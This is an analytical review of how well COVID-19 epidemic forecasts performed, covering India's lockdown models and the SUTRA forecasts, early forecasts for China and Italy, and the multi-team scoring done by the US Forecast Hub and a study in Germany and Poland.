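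Dhar dropped the age groups and found that a much simpler model gives almost the same answer. The model starts with 20 infected people and an R0 of 3.36, and the lockdown begins after 19 days, when about 490 people are infected. If the lockdown stops all transmission at once, the number of infected people falls by a fourteenth a day as they recover. It then takes 14 × ln(49), or about 54 days, to reach 10 infected people, close to the original 49 days.

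He then made the lockdown slightly more realistic. If contacts decline over several days instead of immediately, the time needed rises to 68 days. If a tenth of contacts also continue, because people still have to buy food, it rises to 101 days. If 30% of contacts continue, each case infects just over one other person (0.3 × 3.36), so the target is never reached.

The target was arbitrary, and Dhar asks why it should be 10 infected people instead of 100. In the simple model, reaching 100 takes about 22 days, close to the three weeks that were too short in the original model. His other objections include that the model has no latent period and that it treats confirmed cases as the people spreading infection, when most of them have already been identified. He also found that reported cases departed from the predicted path as soon as the lockdown began.

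*Mathematical Modelling to Assess the Impact of Lockdown on COVID-19 Transmission* (2020) presents another model, in which lockdown had to last 21 days to slow the epidemic and 42 days to cut cases significantly. India's lockdown reached its 42nd day on 5 May, and on 11 May the country reported 4,213 new cases, its highest daily figure until then. *A Comprehensive Public Health Evaluation of Lockdown as a Non-pharmaceutical Intervention* (2020) notes that new cases were not declining after nine weeks, and that the total had passed 298,000 by 11 June.

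A likely explanation is that the real lockdown cut contacts by far less than the models assumed. Using the SUTRA model, Agrawal, Kanitkar and colleagues (2021) estimate that it halved β, from 0.33 to 0.16. They set γ at 0.1, so each case still infected about 1.6 others, and stopping growth would have required cutting β by 70%. The exact numbers depend on γ, but estimates of the reproduction number from SAPHIRE and SEIR-fansy were also above 1 in every phase of the lockdown. Extending a lockdown of that strength would have slowed the epidemic without ending it.

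### No new cases by 16 May

On 24 April 2020, V.K. Paul, a member of the government's policy body NITI Aayog and head of its committee on medical management, showed a graph at the daily health ministry briefing. According to The Hindu, it showed new cases peaking at a little above 1,500 a day from 3 May, falling to 1,000 by 12 May and reaching zero on 16 May. The newspaper reported the next day that members of Paul's committee disagreed with the forecast.

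India reported 3,970 new cases on 16 May. The cumulative total had risen from 23,452 on the day of the briefing to 85,940, and it passed 100,000 three days later.

An SIR model would have been enough to rule out this graph on the day it appeared. When only a small share of the population has been infected, as in India that spring, new infections in an SIR model with a constant β can't fall faster than γ, apart from the sudden drop when a measure begins. With an infectious period of 10 days, the limit is 10% a day, so getting from 1,500 new cases a day to fewer than one takes at least 73 days, but the graph showed it happening in 13. Gautam Menon, a professor of physics and biology at Ashoka University, told Bharadwaj that no epidemiological model would predict zero cases by a given date.

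Paul apologised on 22 May, when the total stood at 118,447 cases. In ThePrint's *Govt apologises for ‘misconception’ month after graph said India to halt Covid*, he says that he never claimed cases would fall to zero and that the line was a "mathematical trendline". If so, the method explains why the line reached zero. A trendline fitted to daily counts does not model the infected people who must recover before the epidemic can end, so it can reach zero on any date and even go below it. Paul also told reporters that the course of the epidemic depended on people's behaviour, which could not be put into an equation.

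A real compartmental model could be nearly as optimistic. Sarkar and Khajanchi (2020), in *Modeling and forecasting of the COVID-19 pandemic in India*, fitted a six-compartment model to cases up to 30 April. Their abstract predicts a "95% reduction of outbreak" on 26 June, which sounds like a fall in daily cases, but in the text it means that 95% of India's eventual total cases would have occurred by that date.

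The projections for 17 May were 64,838 cumulative cases with a strictly enforced third phase of lockdown and 70,948 without it. The count on 16 May was 21% above the higher figure. By 11 June India had about 3% of the 10 million cases it reached on 18 December.

The main forecast kept the model's R0 for India constant at 2.05. At that value, new cases start to fall only when about half of the people who were susceptible at the start no longer are. Yet the forecast peaks below 2,500 new cases a day, which is possible only if the model began with a tiny fraction of India's population as susceptible, or moved susceptible people into home quarantine on a scale that never happened. Sarkar and Khajanchi assumed the initial size of each group, so the early peak seems to come mostly from that assumption.

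### Eleven weeks without a change of lockdown

Forecasting was easier for the five models that Purkayastha and colleagues compared, because no national lockdown began or ended during the test period, from mid-October to the end of December 2020. A model that assumes transmission stays at its latest level should forecast such a period well, but the five models' errors for new cases in November and December ranged from 17% to 208%.

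They also scored two of the models on active cases, which are reported cases that have not yet ended in recovery or death. Active cases are a harder test than cumulative ones because they can fall, as they did in India, from 570,000 at the end of October to 260,000 at the end of December. The published average symmetric errors are 35% for SEIR-fansy and 38% for eSIR, compared with 2% and 7% for cumulative cases. If these averages also come from dividing by the sum of forecast and outcome, as the cumulative ones seem to, then a typical projection of active cases was more than twice the actual number. The paper's root mean squared relative errors, 111% for SEIR-fansy and 228% for eSIR, support this reading.

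The 95% intervals for cumulative cases were also unreliable:

| Model | 30 November (9.46 million counted) | 31 December (10.29 million counted) |
|---|---|---|
| Curve fit | 10.83–11.43 | 12.81–13.93 |
| eSIR | 8.38–13.93 | 9.88–21.81 |
| SAPHIRE | 8.17–9.67 | 8.19–10.35 |
| SEIR-fansy | 9.54–10.30 | 10.57–11.40 |

The paper recommends SEIR-fansy, but that model's intervals did not contain the count on either date. The eSIR intervals contained it both times, but the December interval is 12 million cases wide, more than India had reported since the start of the pandemic. SAPHIRE did best here, with intervals that contained the count and were narrow enough to be useful.

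The fifth model, Flaxman's, works backwards from deaths and doesn't project reported cases. Its average error for cumulative deaths was 0.8%, but using cumulative totals makes forecasts of deaths look more accurate, as it does for cases.

### "Past its peak"

India's Department of Science and Technology had planned a national "supermodel" that would draw on every modelling group in the country. The department wanted common benchmarks to compare the models, and a small committee of experts took up the task. Mathukumalli Vidyasagar, an electrical engineer, chaired the committee, and its members included the computer scientist Manindra Agrawal and Madhuri Kanitkar, a general in the armed forces.

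In October 2020 the committee announced that India was past its peak. The Sangai Express' *Covid peak over, can be controlled early next year, says panel* (2020) reports that by then daily cases had dropped from more than 97,000 to 61,871. BloombergQuint's *India May Contain Virus Spread by February, Expert Panel Says* quotes the committee's forecast of "minimal active symptomatic infections by February-end". According to DW, the forecast depended on people following health protocols and the government not relaxing distancing rules any further.

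The committee correctly forecast that cases would keep falling through the winter. But it estimated that 30% of Indians had antibodies, while the national survey that autumn found 6.6%. It also forecast a total of 10.6 million symptomatic infections (Business Standard, 2020), and reported cases alone reached 10.29 million by the end of December.

According to The Wire Science's *After Centre Ignored INSACOG Warning, Surge Undoes ‘Supermodel’ Predictions* (2021), Agrawal said in late February 2021 that the model suggested about 500,000 more cases over the next ten weeks. On 26 April, India reported 352,991 cases in a single day.

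### How SUTRA works

By spring 2021 the forecasts were known as SUTRA, for Susceptible, Undetected, Tested positive, Removed Approach. The model dates from after the committee had finished, according to the programme for a talk by Vidyasagar (2021), in *SUTRA*, though news reports often treat it as the committee's.

SUTRA divides infected people into those who have tested positive and those who remain undetected. The model assumes that people who test positive isolate themselves and infect nobody. Agrawal and colleagues show that, after a few days, detected cases settle at a constant share ε of all infections, so the model can work with reported cases alone. Its main equation, rearranged, is

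new cases tomorrow = β̃ × active cases today × (1 − cumulative cases / ceiling)

Here β̃ is nearly equal to β, and all counts are of detected cases. The ceiling is approximately the population times ε times the reach, which is the share of the population that the epidemic can currently get to. The reach excludes people in villages without the virus and in gated communities that have kept it out.

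This is an SIR model of reported cases in which the population size is also estimated. With γ fixed at 0.1, a linear regression on daily case counts gives both β̃ and the population size. When new data stop fitting the equation, the modellers start a new phase and estimate both values again. The estimates drift at the start of each phase, and forecasts become stable only after that.

The model needed 18 phases to describe India's epidemic between March 2020 and June 2022, one every seven weeks on average, and its parameters were drifting for nearly a third of that time. According to The Wire Science, Agrawal told The Hindu that the model could make predictions only by assuming that the phase didn't change. Because phases changed so often, a forecast more than a few weeks ahead usually runs into the next phase, and the model can't predict when that phase will begin or what its parameter values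 will be.

### The second wave

At a meeting on 2 April 2021, Agrawal's team told a senior official coordinating the pandemic response that the second wave would peak by the third week of April, most likely at around 100,000 cases a day. Biswal (2021) quotes Agrawal telling the press that the peak would come between 15 and 20 April, but that its height was uncertain because cases were rising so sharply. India reported 81,466 new cases on 2 April (NDTV, 2021), so the forecast implied a further rise of about a quarter.

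Cases more than quadrupled over the next 24 days. The team revised the forecast several times:

| Date of forecast | Forecast peak in new cases | Forecast peak in active cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | about 100,000 a day, 15–20 April | |
| 23 April | | 3.3–3.5 million, 11–15 May |
| 26 April | 440,000 a day, 4–8 May | 3.8–4.8 million, 14–18 May |

The second forecast comes from Rediff (2021) and the third from Rediff's *India to have 38-48 lakh active Covid cases in mid-May* (2021; a lakh is 100,000). The third was good. Reported cases peaked in the first week of May at a little over 400,000 a day, and Agrawal and colleagues count the forecast of the peak's timing and height, made ten days ahead, as a success. But cases on 26 April had already reached 80% of the forecast peak. A correct forecast at the start of April would have been far more useful to hospitals that were about to run short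 of oxygen.

The later version of their paper lets us reconstruct what went wrong. For the phase that began on 11 February, it gives β as 0.38, the reach as 0.46 and one infection in 32 as detected. In a population of 1.34 billion, these values limit total reported cases to about 19 million. India had already reported about 12.3 million by 2 April, almost two thirds of that limit. Running the equation forward from that day's 614,000 active cases gives a peak of about 94,000 new cases a day in mid-April, close to what the team told the government.

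For the next phase, the paper gives a lower β of 0.28 and a reach of 0.83, which raises the ceiling to about 35 million. With these values, the same calculation gives a peak of about 340,000 new cases a day at the beginning of May, less than a fifth below the real peak and only a few days early. The team estimated these values with hindsight, so the calculation doesn't prove which numbers they used on 2 April. It does show that a ceiling that was much too low is enough to explain the failed forecast.

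In a statement on 2 May, reprinted in The Samikhsya's *Scientists working on SUTRA model for charting trajectory of COVID-19*, the team said the forecast was incorrect because a model can predict the future only if the virus and its transmissibility don't change much. The team also denied reports that it had warned the government in March. IndBiz's *Indian scientists explain limitations of mathematical model to predict trajectory of Covid-19* (2021), a government summary, adds that predictions needed continual readjustment, sometimes daily.

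The team's own table supports only part of this defence. Transmissibility (β) did change, but mostly before the forecast. It had already doubled, from 0.19 to 0.38, in the phase that began in February, and it fell afterwards as states imposed restrictions. The number that changed after 2 April was the reach, as the epidemic spread to people the model had treated as out of its range. By the table's dates, the new phase began on 30 March and its values kept drifting until 24 April, so the forecast came at the start of a period in which the method isn't supposed to work.

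Agrawal and colleagues attribute the jump in reach to the Delta variant, and say they have repeatedly seen reach rise a month or more after β does. A modeller aware of that pattern could have published a second scenario with a higher ceiling on 2 April. Ceilings of 19 million and 35 million would have given the government a range of roughly 100,000 to 340,000 cases a day to plan for.

### What the critics said

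Menon accepted that nobody could have predicted the second wave long in advance, because it depended on the emergence of new variants. But in an interview with Varshney (2021), *‘SUTRA modellers’ claim of India reaching herd immunity last September was wrong’*, he said that once cases were rising faster than in the first wave, the modellers should have looked for the cause and worked through different scenarios. He also thought that they had understated the uncertainty, treated all Indians alike regardless of age, and approached the problem as an exercise in fitting data. His own group expected a peak in mid-May, give or take two or three weeks, a range that acknowledges the uncertainty but is too wide to be much help in planning.

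The two sides disagreed most about immunity. Agrawal suggested that the model went wrong because of the first national antibody survey, which put past infection at 0.73% of the population in mid-2020. He thought the true figure was lower, which would have left more people susceptible. Menon was surprised that the modellers blamed the surveys, which had contradicted their claim that India was close to herd immunity. The surveys seem the better guide, since a model that used the figure of 24.1% from the turn of the year would have left about three quarters of the population susceptible.

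Members of INSACOG, the consortium that sequences virus samples for the government, said they had warned officials in March about a dangerous new variant. Renu Swarup, the official who led the consortium, denied seeing any report that predicted a very large or exponential rise. K. VijayRaghavan, the government's principal scientific adviser, said he had expected a second wave, but a smaller one than the first. According to Daily Excelsior's *Ferocity of second wave was not predicted* (2021), he said several parameters could change together and produce a much larger wave.

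The government had originally planned to compare many models, and Menon thought its main mistake was to rely on one. Several groups working separately would probably have disagreed about how many people the epidemic could still reach, and officials would have seen that the peak of 100,000 depended on that number.

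## How did forecasts for the first lockdowns in China and Italy turn out?

India's lockdown slowed the epidemic but did not end it. The earlier lockdowns in China and Italy brought new cases down, so forecasters had to predict when cases would fall and how many there would be in total. China closed off Wuhan and imposed controls nationwide on 23 January 2020. Italy locked down Lombardy, its worst-hit region, on 8 March and the whole country two days later. It tightened the rules twice more that month and began to relax them on 4 May.

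Accuracy depended mostly on when the forecast was made. Forecasts made before the lockdown had affected case counts predicted totals up to five times too high or nine times too low. Later forecasts, made while the lockdown was still in place, were usually within 40% of the actual total. Very few forecasts extended past a reopening, and those that did are hard to check.

### Before the lockdown showed in the counts

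A change in contacts takes about two weeks to show up in reported cases, so a forecaster in the first days of a lockdown has to either extend the earlier growth or assume how far transmission will fall. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting the long-term trend of COVID-19 epidemic using a dynamic model*, assumed that Rt would fall along a smooth curve. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Modified SEIR and AI prediction of the epidemics trend of COVID-19*, assumed that daily contacts per person fell from 15 to 3 on 23 January and would rise to 10 on 1 March. *Data-based analysis, modelling and forecasting of the COVID-19 outbreak* uses the same infection rate for Hubei, the province around Wuhan, before and after the lockdown. Fanelli and Piazza (2020), in *Analysis and forecast of COVID-19 spreading in China, Italy and France*, also used a single infection rate for Italy, and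 their data ended three days after Lombardy's lockdown began.

| Forecast | Data up to | Lockdown effect in the model | Forecast total cases | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, China outside Hubei | 25 January | Rt falls towards 0.05–0.35 | 65,282 by 10 March | 13,005 |
| The same, one day later | 26 January | The same | 12,506 by 10 March | 13,005 |
| Yang and colleagues, all of China | 9 February | Contacts fall by 80% | 122,122 (89,741–156,794) | 80,653 by 6 March |
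| *Data-based analysis, modelling and forecasting of the COVID-19 outbreak*, Hubei | 10 February | None | 180,000 (45,000–760,000) by 29 February | 64,000–68,000 |
| Fanelli and Piazza, Italy | 11 March | None | about 23,000 | 214,457 by 7 May |

Sun and colleagues modelled Rt as R∞ + (R0 − R∞)e^(−θt). They estimated R0, the final value R∞, the rate of decline θ and two durations from the case counts, but restricted R∞ to between 0.05 and 0.35, θ to above 0.05 and R0 to at most 7. Within those limits, Rt drops below 1 within seven weeks of 20 January whatever the case counts are, so the model could not have forecast a failed lockdown.

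The paper's abstract features its forecast of 27 January, which was only 4% too low six weeks ahead. The forecast from the day before was five times too high. Six or seven days of counts are too few to determine five unknown numbers, so the accuracy of the 27 January forecast was probably partly luck. On the same date, the forecast for Hubei outside Wuhan was 65,763 cases, but about 18,000 were counted. The forecast for Wuhan was too low, because a shortage of tests had made new cases seem to decline.

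Yang and colleagues' forecast of the national total was 51% above the count that *Prediction of the COVID-19 epidemic trends based on SEIR and AI models* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives for 6 March, when the outbreak was nearly over. That count was also below the forecast's 95% interval. The error came almost entirely from outside Hubei. They forecast 59,578 cases for Hubei, about 12% too few, which leaves 62,500 for the rest of the country, almost five times the real number. Yet they separately forecast only 1,511 cases for Guangdong, one of the two worst-hit provinces after Hubei. If all 30 provinces and regions outside Hubei had that many cases, their total would be about 45,000. The national forecast is therefore inconsistent with the provincial ones, and a likely reason is that it treats China as one evenly mixing population.

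Yang and colleagues also forecast that active cases would peak on 28 February. Fanelli and Piazza's fits to Chinese data imply a peak between 15 and 19 February, and *Effective mitigation strategy in early stage of COVID-19 pandemic in China* likewise found that the outbreak was under control from the middle of the month. Yang and colleagues had assumed a seven-day incubation period. They found that a shorter one would give an earlier peak and a smaller epidemic, and they cite a later estimate of three days, which would explain why their forecast was too late and too high. Hubei's change to its diagnostic criteria on 12 February also complicates the comparison. Yang and colleagues had fitted the model only to laboratory-confirmed cases, and without the 21,960 clinically diagnosed cases in Wuhan the national count is about 59,000, less than half the forecast.

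The forecast for Hubei that assumed a constant infection rate was already 30% too high by 20 February, at 83,000 cases against a count of 64,084. The paper notes that the count was well within the forecast's bounds, but the upper bound was 17 times the lower one, so the range was of little use for planning hospital care.

### A population of 23,000

Fanelli and Piazza, by contrast, forecast too few cases for Italy. Using a four-group model that counts the dead separately from the recovered, they predicted a peak around 21 March with about 15,000 active cases. On 13 April, Lombardy and neighbouring Emilia-Romagna together had 15,518 people in hospital with COVID-19.

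The forecast for Italy was too low because it used a susceptible population of 23,030, estimated from the case counts, instead of the country's 60 million people. Total cases in the model could never exceed that number. *Epidemic evolution models to the test of Covid-19* describes exponential growth in Italy for only about a week, followed by slower growth, before containment had any effect. In a model with a constant infection rate, growth slows only as susceptible people run out, so fitting the model to the slowdown produced a very small population. India's SUTRA model failed in April 2021 because of a similar limit on total cases.

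They considered the forecast robust because the same method, fitted to Chinese data up to 15 February, had correctly predicted when China would peak. But China had been under lockdown for three weeks by then, and the data already contained the slowdown that led to the peak. The Italian data contained no lockdown effect, so the Chinese test gave little reason for confidence in the Italian forecast.

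The small population also distorted their advice on the lockdown. They simulated cuts in the infection rate of 50% and 90%, and concluded that only a cut of 80–90% within days would noticeably help. Their fitted values imply an R0 of about 9.4, because they assumed that patients stay infectious until they recover or die, which takes 28 days on average. Halving the infection rate lowers R0 to 4.7, and in a population of 23,000 the virus then still reaches almost everyone. They suggested 2,000 ventilators for all of Italy, but on 3 April Lombardy alone had 1,381 people in intensive care. They forecast about 9,300 deaths in total, but Italy had recorded 29,684 by 7 May.

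### Lombardy with an assumed cut

Four of the Hubei forecasters took a different approach to Lombardy. In *Tracing day-zero and forecasting the COVID-19 outbreak in Lombardy, Italy*, Russo, Anastassopoulou and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to counts from 21 February to 8 March and estimated an R0 of 4.53. They then assumed that the transmission rate fell to 48% of its earlier value from 8 March and to 28% from 20 March. These figures combine falls in mobility of about 40% and 65%, based on Google's phone data, with a further 20% reduction for caution.

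The model was checked against confirmed cases from 9 to 19 March and run to 4 May. The average of the simulations nearly matched reported cases for the whole two months, which looks like an excellent forecast.

In the model, the reproduction number falls from 4.53 to 0.99 by 4 May. The assumed cuts account for about 92% of this fall, bringing the number down to 1.27. Growing immunity accounts for the rest, since about a fifth of the population has recovered by then. Without the cuts, infections in the model double about every three days, and most of Lombardy's 10 million people would have caught the virus by mid-April.

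The assumptions were also unavailable on 8 March, because the mobility figures for the second cut cover the period up to 30 April, almost the end of the forecast. The exercise shows that a compartmental model can reproduce two months of a lockdown given roughly the right transmission rate, but a forecaster in early March would have had to guess that rate.

A good match on 9–19 March is also weak evidence that the 48% figure was right. In the model, people are confirmed three days after infection on average, so a cut in transmission on 8 March affects confirmed cases almost immediately. Real reporting delays were longer, and most people confirmed in those days had probably caught the virus before the lockdown.

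A forecast can also match active cases but get new cases wrong. Active cases can keep rising long after new cases fall, because patients count as active for weeks. The model's reproduction number stays above 1 until around the start of May, so its infections keep growing slowly through April. But Italy's daily diagnoses had peaked around 23 March, according to *An Efficient COVID-19 Prediction Model*.

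The model's forecast of deaths was clearly inaccurate. Russo and colleagues attribute this to full intensive care units, since the share of confirmed cases that ended in death nearly doubled, from 9–10% to 17–18%.

### Why a good fit is not a forecast

Paggi (2020), in *Simulation of Covid-19 epidemic evolution*, asked whether compartmental models can predict epidemics. His model has five parameters and includes people without symptoms, whom the official counts mostly miss. He used a search algorithm to find the parameter values that best fit the numbers of infected, recovered and dead in six Italian regions from 24 February to 12 April.

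Those seven weeks include the local "red zone", the regional and national lockdowns and the later tightening, but each region has a single set of parameters for the whole period, which Paggi calls "effective" parameters. The fits were close, especially for active cases, in regions as different as Lombardy and the Aosta Valley.

He then tested the model on Lombardy by fitting it to the first 20 days of data, then the first 21, and so on up to 49, and running each fit to day 150. The forecasts varied widely. The predicted final numbers of dead and recovered kept rising as he added days, although more slowly after day 42, and he concluded that the forecasts had not converged.

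The equations suggest why a model can fit the data well but forecast badly. Lombardy's growth slowed at least partly because people had fewer contacts, but Paggi's model, like that of Fanelli and Piazza, can reproduce the slowdown only through a shortage of susceptible people. The fitting algorithm can create that shortage by adding asymptomatic infections, which the available counts can't rule out. If the algorithm did that, the model would also be wrong about reopening, because it would have too few people left to infect.

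### While the lockdown held

Forecasting became easier once the lockdown's effect was in the data and the rules stayed the same. On 11 February, Sun and colleagues forecast that China outside Hubei would have 13,006 cases by 10 March, one more than the actual count. About 10,800 of those cases had already occurred, but the model correctly predicted the remaining 2,200. Their 14 February forecast for Wuhan was 9% too high. Before making it, they had spread the sudden batch of clinically diagnosed cases over the preceding week.

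The forecasts for Italy were less accurate, and both were too low. Jia, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Extended SIR Prediction of the Epidemics Trend of COVID-19 in Italy*, used the eSIR model with data up to 2 April to forecast 182,051 total cases, with an interval from 116,114 to 274,378, and an end to the epidemic around 5 August. On 1 April, *An Efficient COVID-19 Prediction Model* forecast a total of about 136,000, with a 95% interval of only 134,000 to 139,000. By 7 May the count was 214,457, which was still inside the first interval but well above the second.

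That second forecast comes from a logistic curve, not a compartmental model. The curve is symmetrical, so new cases fall as fast as they rose. With the fitted growth rate of 0.18 a day, they eventually fall by 16% a day. Like India's graph of zero cases by 16 May, that is too fast for a realistic SIR model. It would require an average infectious period of less than six days and no transmission. Italy's lockdown came nowhere near stopping transmission, and cases fell much more slowly than they had risen.

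Malaysia's lockdown allows a comparison of total and daily cases over short horizons. Law and colleagues fitted their model, in which transmission declines by a fixed share every day, to two, four and six weeks of lockdown data:

| Data used | Total cases, 7 days | Total cases, 14 days | Daily cases, 7 days | Daily cases, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5.6% | 9.8% | 31% | 38% |
| 4 weeks | 1.2% | 2.4% | 36% | 32% |
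| 6 weeks | 1.9% | 3.6% | 50% | 54% |

These are average percentage errors. The paper emphasises that the errors for totals shrank after the first fit, but the largest errors for daily cases came from the fit with the most data. Noise in daily reporting explains only part of this, because the paper compares the forecasts with a five-day moving average. It warns that the projections hold only if past conditions continue, but the daily forecasts were off by a third to a half even though Malaysia's movement order remained in force throughout.

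Forecasting only one day ahead exaggerates a model's accuracy even more. *Predicting and analyzing the COVID-19 epidemic in China* readjusted its model daily to predict the next day's total, and reports errors below 0.1% for China's cumulative cases on 25 February, when the total was barely changing.

### Across the lifting

Reno, Lenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting COVID-19-Associated Hospitalizations under Different Levels of Social Distancing*, projected the number of hospital patients in Lombardy and Emilia-Romagna until November 2020. They didn't project reported cases because they considered the case counts unreliable. Up to 12 April, an extra term in the equations pulled the modelled number of patients towards the observed one, so the close match for that period isn't evidence that the model forecasts well. In a separate run, they switched the term off 15 days earlier, which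 gave a short but genuine test of the forecast. The observed numbers stayed within the range of curves for 1 to 3.2 contacts a day.

They concluded that people in Lombardy, who had about 15 contacts a day before the epidemic, had to stay at about 3 after the lockdown. At 3.5, the lockdown would have to last until early July to avoid a resurgence. Emilia-Romagna could allow 7.4 contacts a day. They attributed the difference to Lombardy's larger outbreak at the start.

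Another possible explanation lies in the published equations, which multiply the number of infectious people by the number of susceptible people without dividing by the population. Both regions also have the same transmission probability, taken from a Chinese study. In the model, an infected person with a given number of contacts therefore infects 2.25 times as many people in Lombardy, with 10 million inhabitants, as in Emilia-Romagna, with 4.5 million. This makes 7.4 contacts in Emilia-Romagna equivalent to 3.3 in Lombardy, which is almost exactly Lombardy's limit. Unless the computer code corrected for population size, the advice that Emilia-Romagna could reopen further seems to be an artefact of the equations.

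Yang and colleagues also projected that if Hubei's quarantine ended early, a second peak would come on 11 March, with about 47,000 active cases. Wuhan stayed closed until 8 April, so their projection can't be checked.

One dated forecast covered Italy's reopening on 4 May. On 27 April, Sun and colleagues forecast total cases a month ahead for five countries. All five forecasts were too low, by 0.2% for Germany, about 8% for France, Spain and Italy, and 16% for the United States. The Italian forecast missed at least 18,000 cases. Given the two-week lag, the reopening can have affected only about the last nine days. The forecast was probably too low more because cases were declining more slowly than the model's steadily falling Rt allowed.

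Italy's second wave came much later. *Combining and comparing regional SARS-CoV-2 epidemic dynamics in Italy* estimates from death data that transmission rose in most regions from early or mid-September and peaked in the second half of October. Of the Italian projections above, only those by Reno and colleagues extend that far, and they assume that contacts stay constant once the restrictions have eased.

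## How accurate were case forecasts when many teams were scored side by side?

Researchers chose which forecasts for India, China and Italy to publish, so these forecasts are a poor sample for judging how accurate such models usually were. A team that forecasts daily can feature a good forecast afterwards, as Sun and colleagues did in their abstract.

Papers also often leave out what readers need to check them. Lopez and colleagues cite a review of US COVID-19 models in which half of the published models gave no probabilities and about a quarter had no reported test of their accuracy. For *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021) screened 386 models to score forecasts of deaths across several countries, but could use only seven. Most of the others had no public, dated copies of their old forecasts.

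A forecast hub removes many of the choices modellers could otherwise make about how their forecasts are evaluated. Teams send their forecasts to a public repository every week in a common format, and the organisers score them all against the same counts. Teams can still join late, skip weeks or leave, but they can't replace a forecast once the outcome is known. They also have to work with the late and incomplete data available at the time, conditions that a modeller testing a method on old data can only imitate.

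### Sixteen months of US forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting case forecasts in July 2020. From 6 August, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) posted a combined forecast on its website. Lopez and colleagues evaluated the forecasts for one to four weeks ahead that were made between 28 July 2020 and 21 December 2021.

During that time 67 teams submitted almost 15 million forecasts. To be scored, a team had to state its uncertainty in full, forecast four weeks ahead, cover nearly all states or at least three quarters of counties, and submit forecasts in at least half of the weeks. That left 9.7 million forecasts from 26 models. These provide less evidence than their number suggests, because 97% were for single counties, and cases in neighbouring counties tend to rise and fall together. All of the forecasts also cover the same few waves.

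Seven of 22 models beat the no-change baseline for states and territories, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. The paper's abstract says most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, which doesn't fit these counts, while its discussion says few did. Models generally did worse against the baseline in small counties than in large ones, although local officials would have had the most use for local forecasts.

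The models' prediction intervals were much too narrow. Only one model, LNQ-ens1, had 95% intervals that contained the outcome at least 90% of the time at every geographic scale, and the worst model's 95% intervals contained it 23% of the time. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any scale.

LNQ-ens1 was the most accurate model on most measures. It combined three machine-learning models, whose weights its developers reset by hand every week. But it stopped forecasting in June 2021, so it never forecast the Delta or Omicron waves. To handle gaps like this, the evaluators compared models in pairs, using only the forecasts that both had made, and then averaged the ratios of their scores. This is sensible, but it assumes that a model's advantage in the weeks it covered would have lasted through the weeks it skipped.

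Lopez and colleagues also sorted the weeks by the state of the epidemic, using estimates of Rt for each state.

| Phase of the forecast week | Most models against the baseline | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Worse | Too few cases |
| Peak | Better | Mostly too few cases, though several teams forecast too many |
| Falling | Worse | Too many cases |
| Trough | Better | Forecasts of a further fall |

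The comparison uses the baseline's average score over all phases, so the models' poor results in rising weeks partly reflect how hard those weeks are for any forecaster, including the baseline. Still, the models clearly responded to changes in the trend too late and by too little.

A forecast of no change can score better than a model that correctly predicts growth because its interval is wider. Suppose cases rise from 1,000 to 1,500 in a week. One team forecasts 1,200 with a 95% interval of 1,100 to 1,300, and the baseline forecasts 1,000 with an interval of 500 to 1,500. The team has the better central estimate but the worse weighted interval score, 237 against 183 for the baseline. Lopez and colleagues explain the real scores the same way, saying that the baseline did better than most teams in rising and falling weeks only because its intervals were wider.

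The worst failures came at the start of surges. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the 95% intervals of the hub's combined forecast contained fewer than half of the state counts, even one week ahead. Coverage fell below half again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. The national forecasts missed the steep fall of January 2021 and the steep rise of December 2021, and both times the intervals contained the reported count only for the first week. The CDC's last posted forecasts, in December 2021, had the worst scores of the period, and in most locations the reported count fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon. The agency stopped publishing case forecasts that month because they had repeatedly failed in this way.

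The models' assumptions about behaviour are a plausible reason for the forecast errors. Only three of the 26 models assumed that social distancing and similar habits would change within the forecast period. In the others, a new closure or reopening could affect the forecast only after it had affected the case counts, which took roughly two weeks. Messy data were not the main reason. Health departments later revised at least one day's count in 17% of state-weeks, but dropping those weeks left the results essentially unchanged, as did dropping weeks with outliers.

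Of the three models that assumed some change, however, only CU-select beat the baseline for both the states and the country. Such an assumption helps only if the team gets the size and date of the change roughly right.

### New restrictions in Germany and Poland

The best test of case forecasts under changing rules is a smaller study, *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) publicly registered their plan for scoring the forecasts on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts were due, so they couldn't choose a measure that suited the results. Thirteen teams took part over the ten weeks to 19 December, as both countries entered their second wave and tightened restrictions. Polish cases then fell, while German cases levelled off and later rose again.

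The forecasts for Germany made on 19 October ranged from a return to the lower case numbers of earlier weeks to exponential growth. Several correctly predicted the upward trend, but the curve then flattened, presumably because of a semi-lockdown and a change in testing rules. Most models, including the combined forecast, predicted too many cases for the first half of November. Many teams did not explicitly account for restrictions and waited for their effect to appear in the data.

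The forecasts that adapted fastest included EpiExpert, an average of predictions that experts and lay people entered in a web app. These forecasters could read about the new rules before the rules affected cases. But Epi1Ger and EpiNow2, two models with no information about restrictions, also adapted quickly.

The table shows average scores for new cases divided by the baseline's score, calculated from the published averages. The baseline assumes no change, so a ratio below 1 means the forecasts scored better than the baseline.

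| Model | Type | Germany, 1 week | Germany, 2 weeks | Poland, 1 week | Poland, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epi1Ger | Compartmental | 0.44 | 0.82 | | |
| DELPHI | Compartmental | 2.23 | 2.41 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| EpiNow2 | Estimated Rt, held constant | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| MOCOS-agent1 | Simulated individuals | | | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| EpiExpert | Human judgement | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
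| Median ensemble | Combination | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

DELPHI's ratios make it look somewhat less accurate than it was, because it had no forecasts for one or two weeks in each country and the study filled those gaps with the worst score that any other model had received.

One week ahead, most of these models were far better than the baseline. Two weeks ahead in Germany, the ensemble was hardly better. Beyond that, almost no model meaningfully beat the baseline for cases in either country. This was partly bad luck, since German cases were flat for about half of the study and the baseline forecasts a flat line. But forecasters can't know in advance when a new restriction will flatten the curve, so the result is still some evidence of how far ahead case forecasts are useful while governments are changing the rules. Bracher and colleagues had focused on one and two weeks for that reason.

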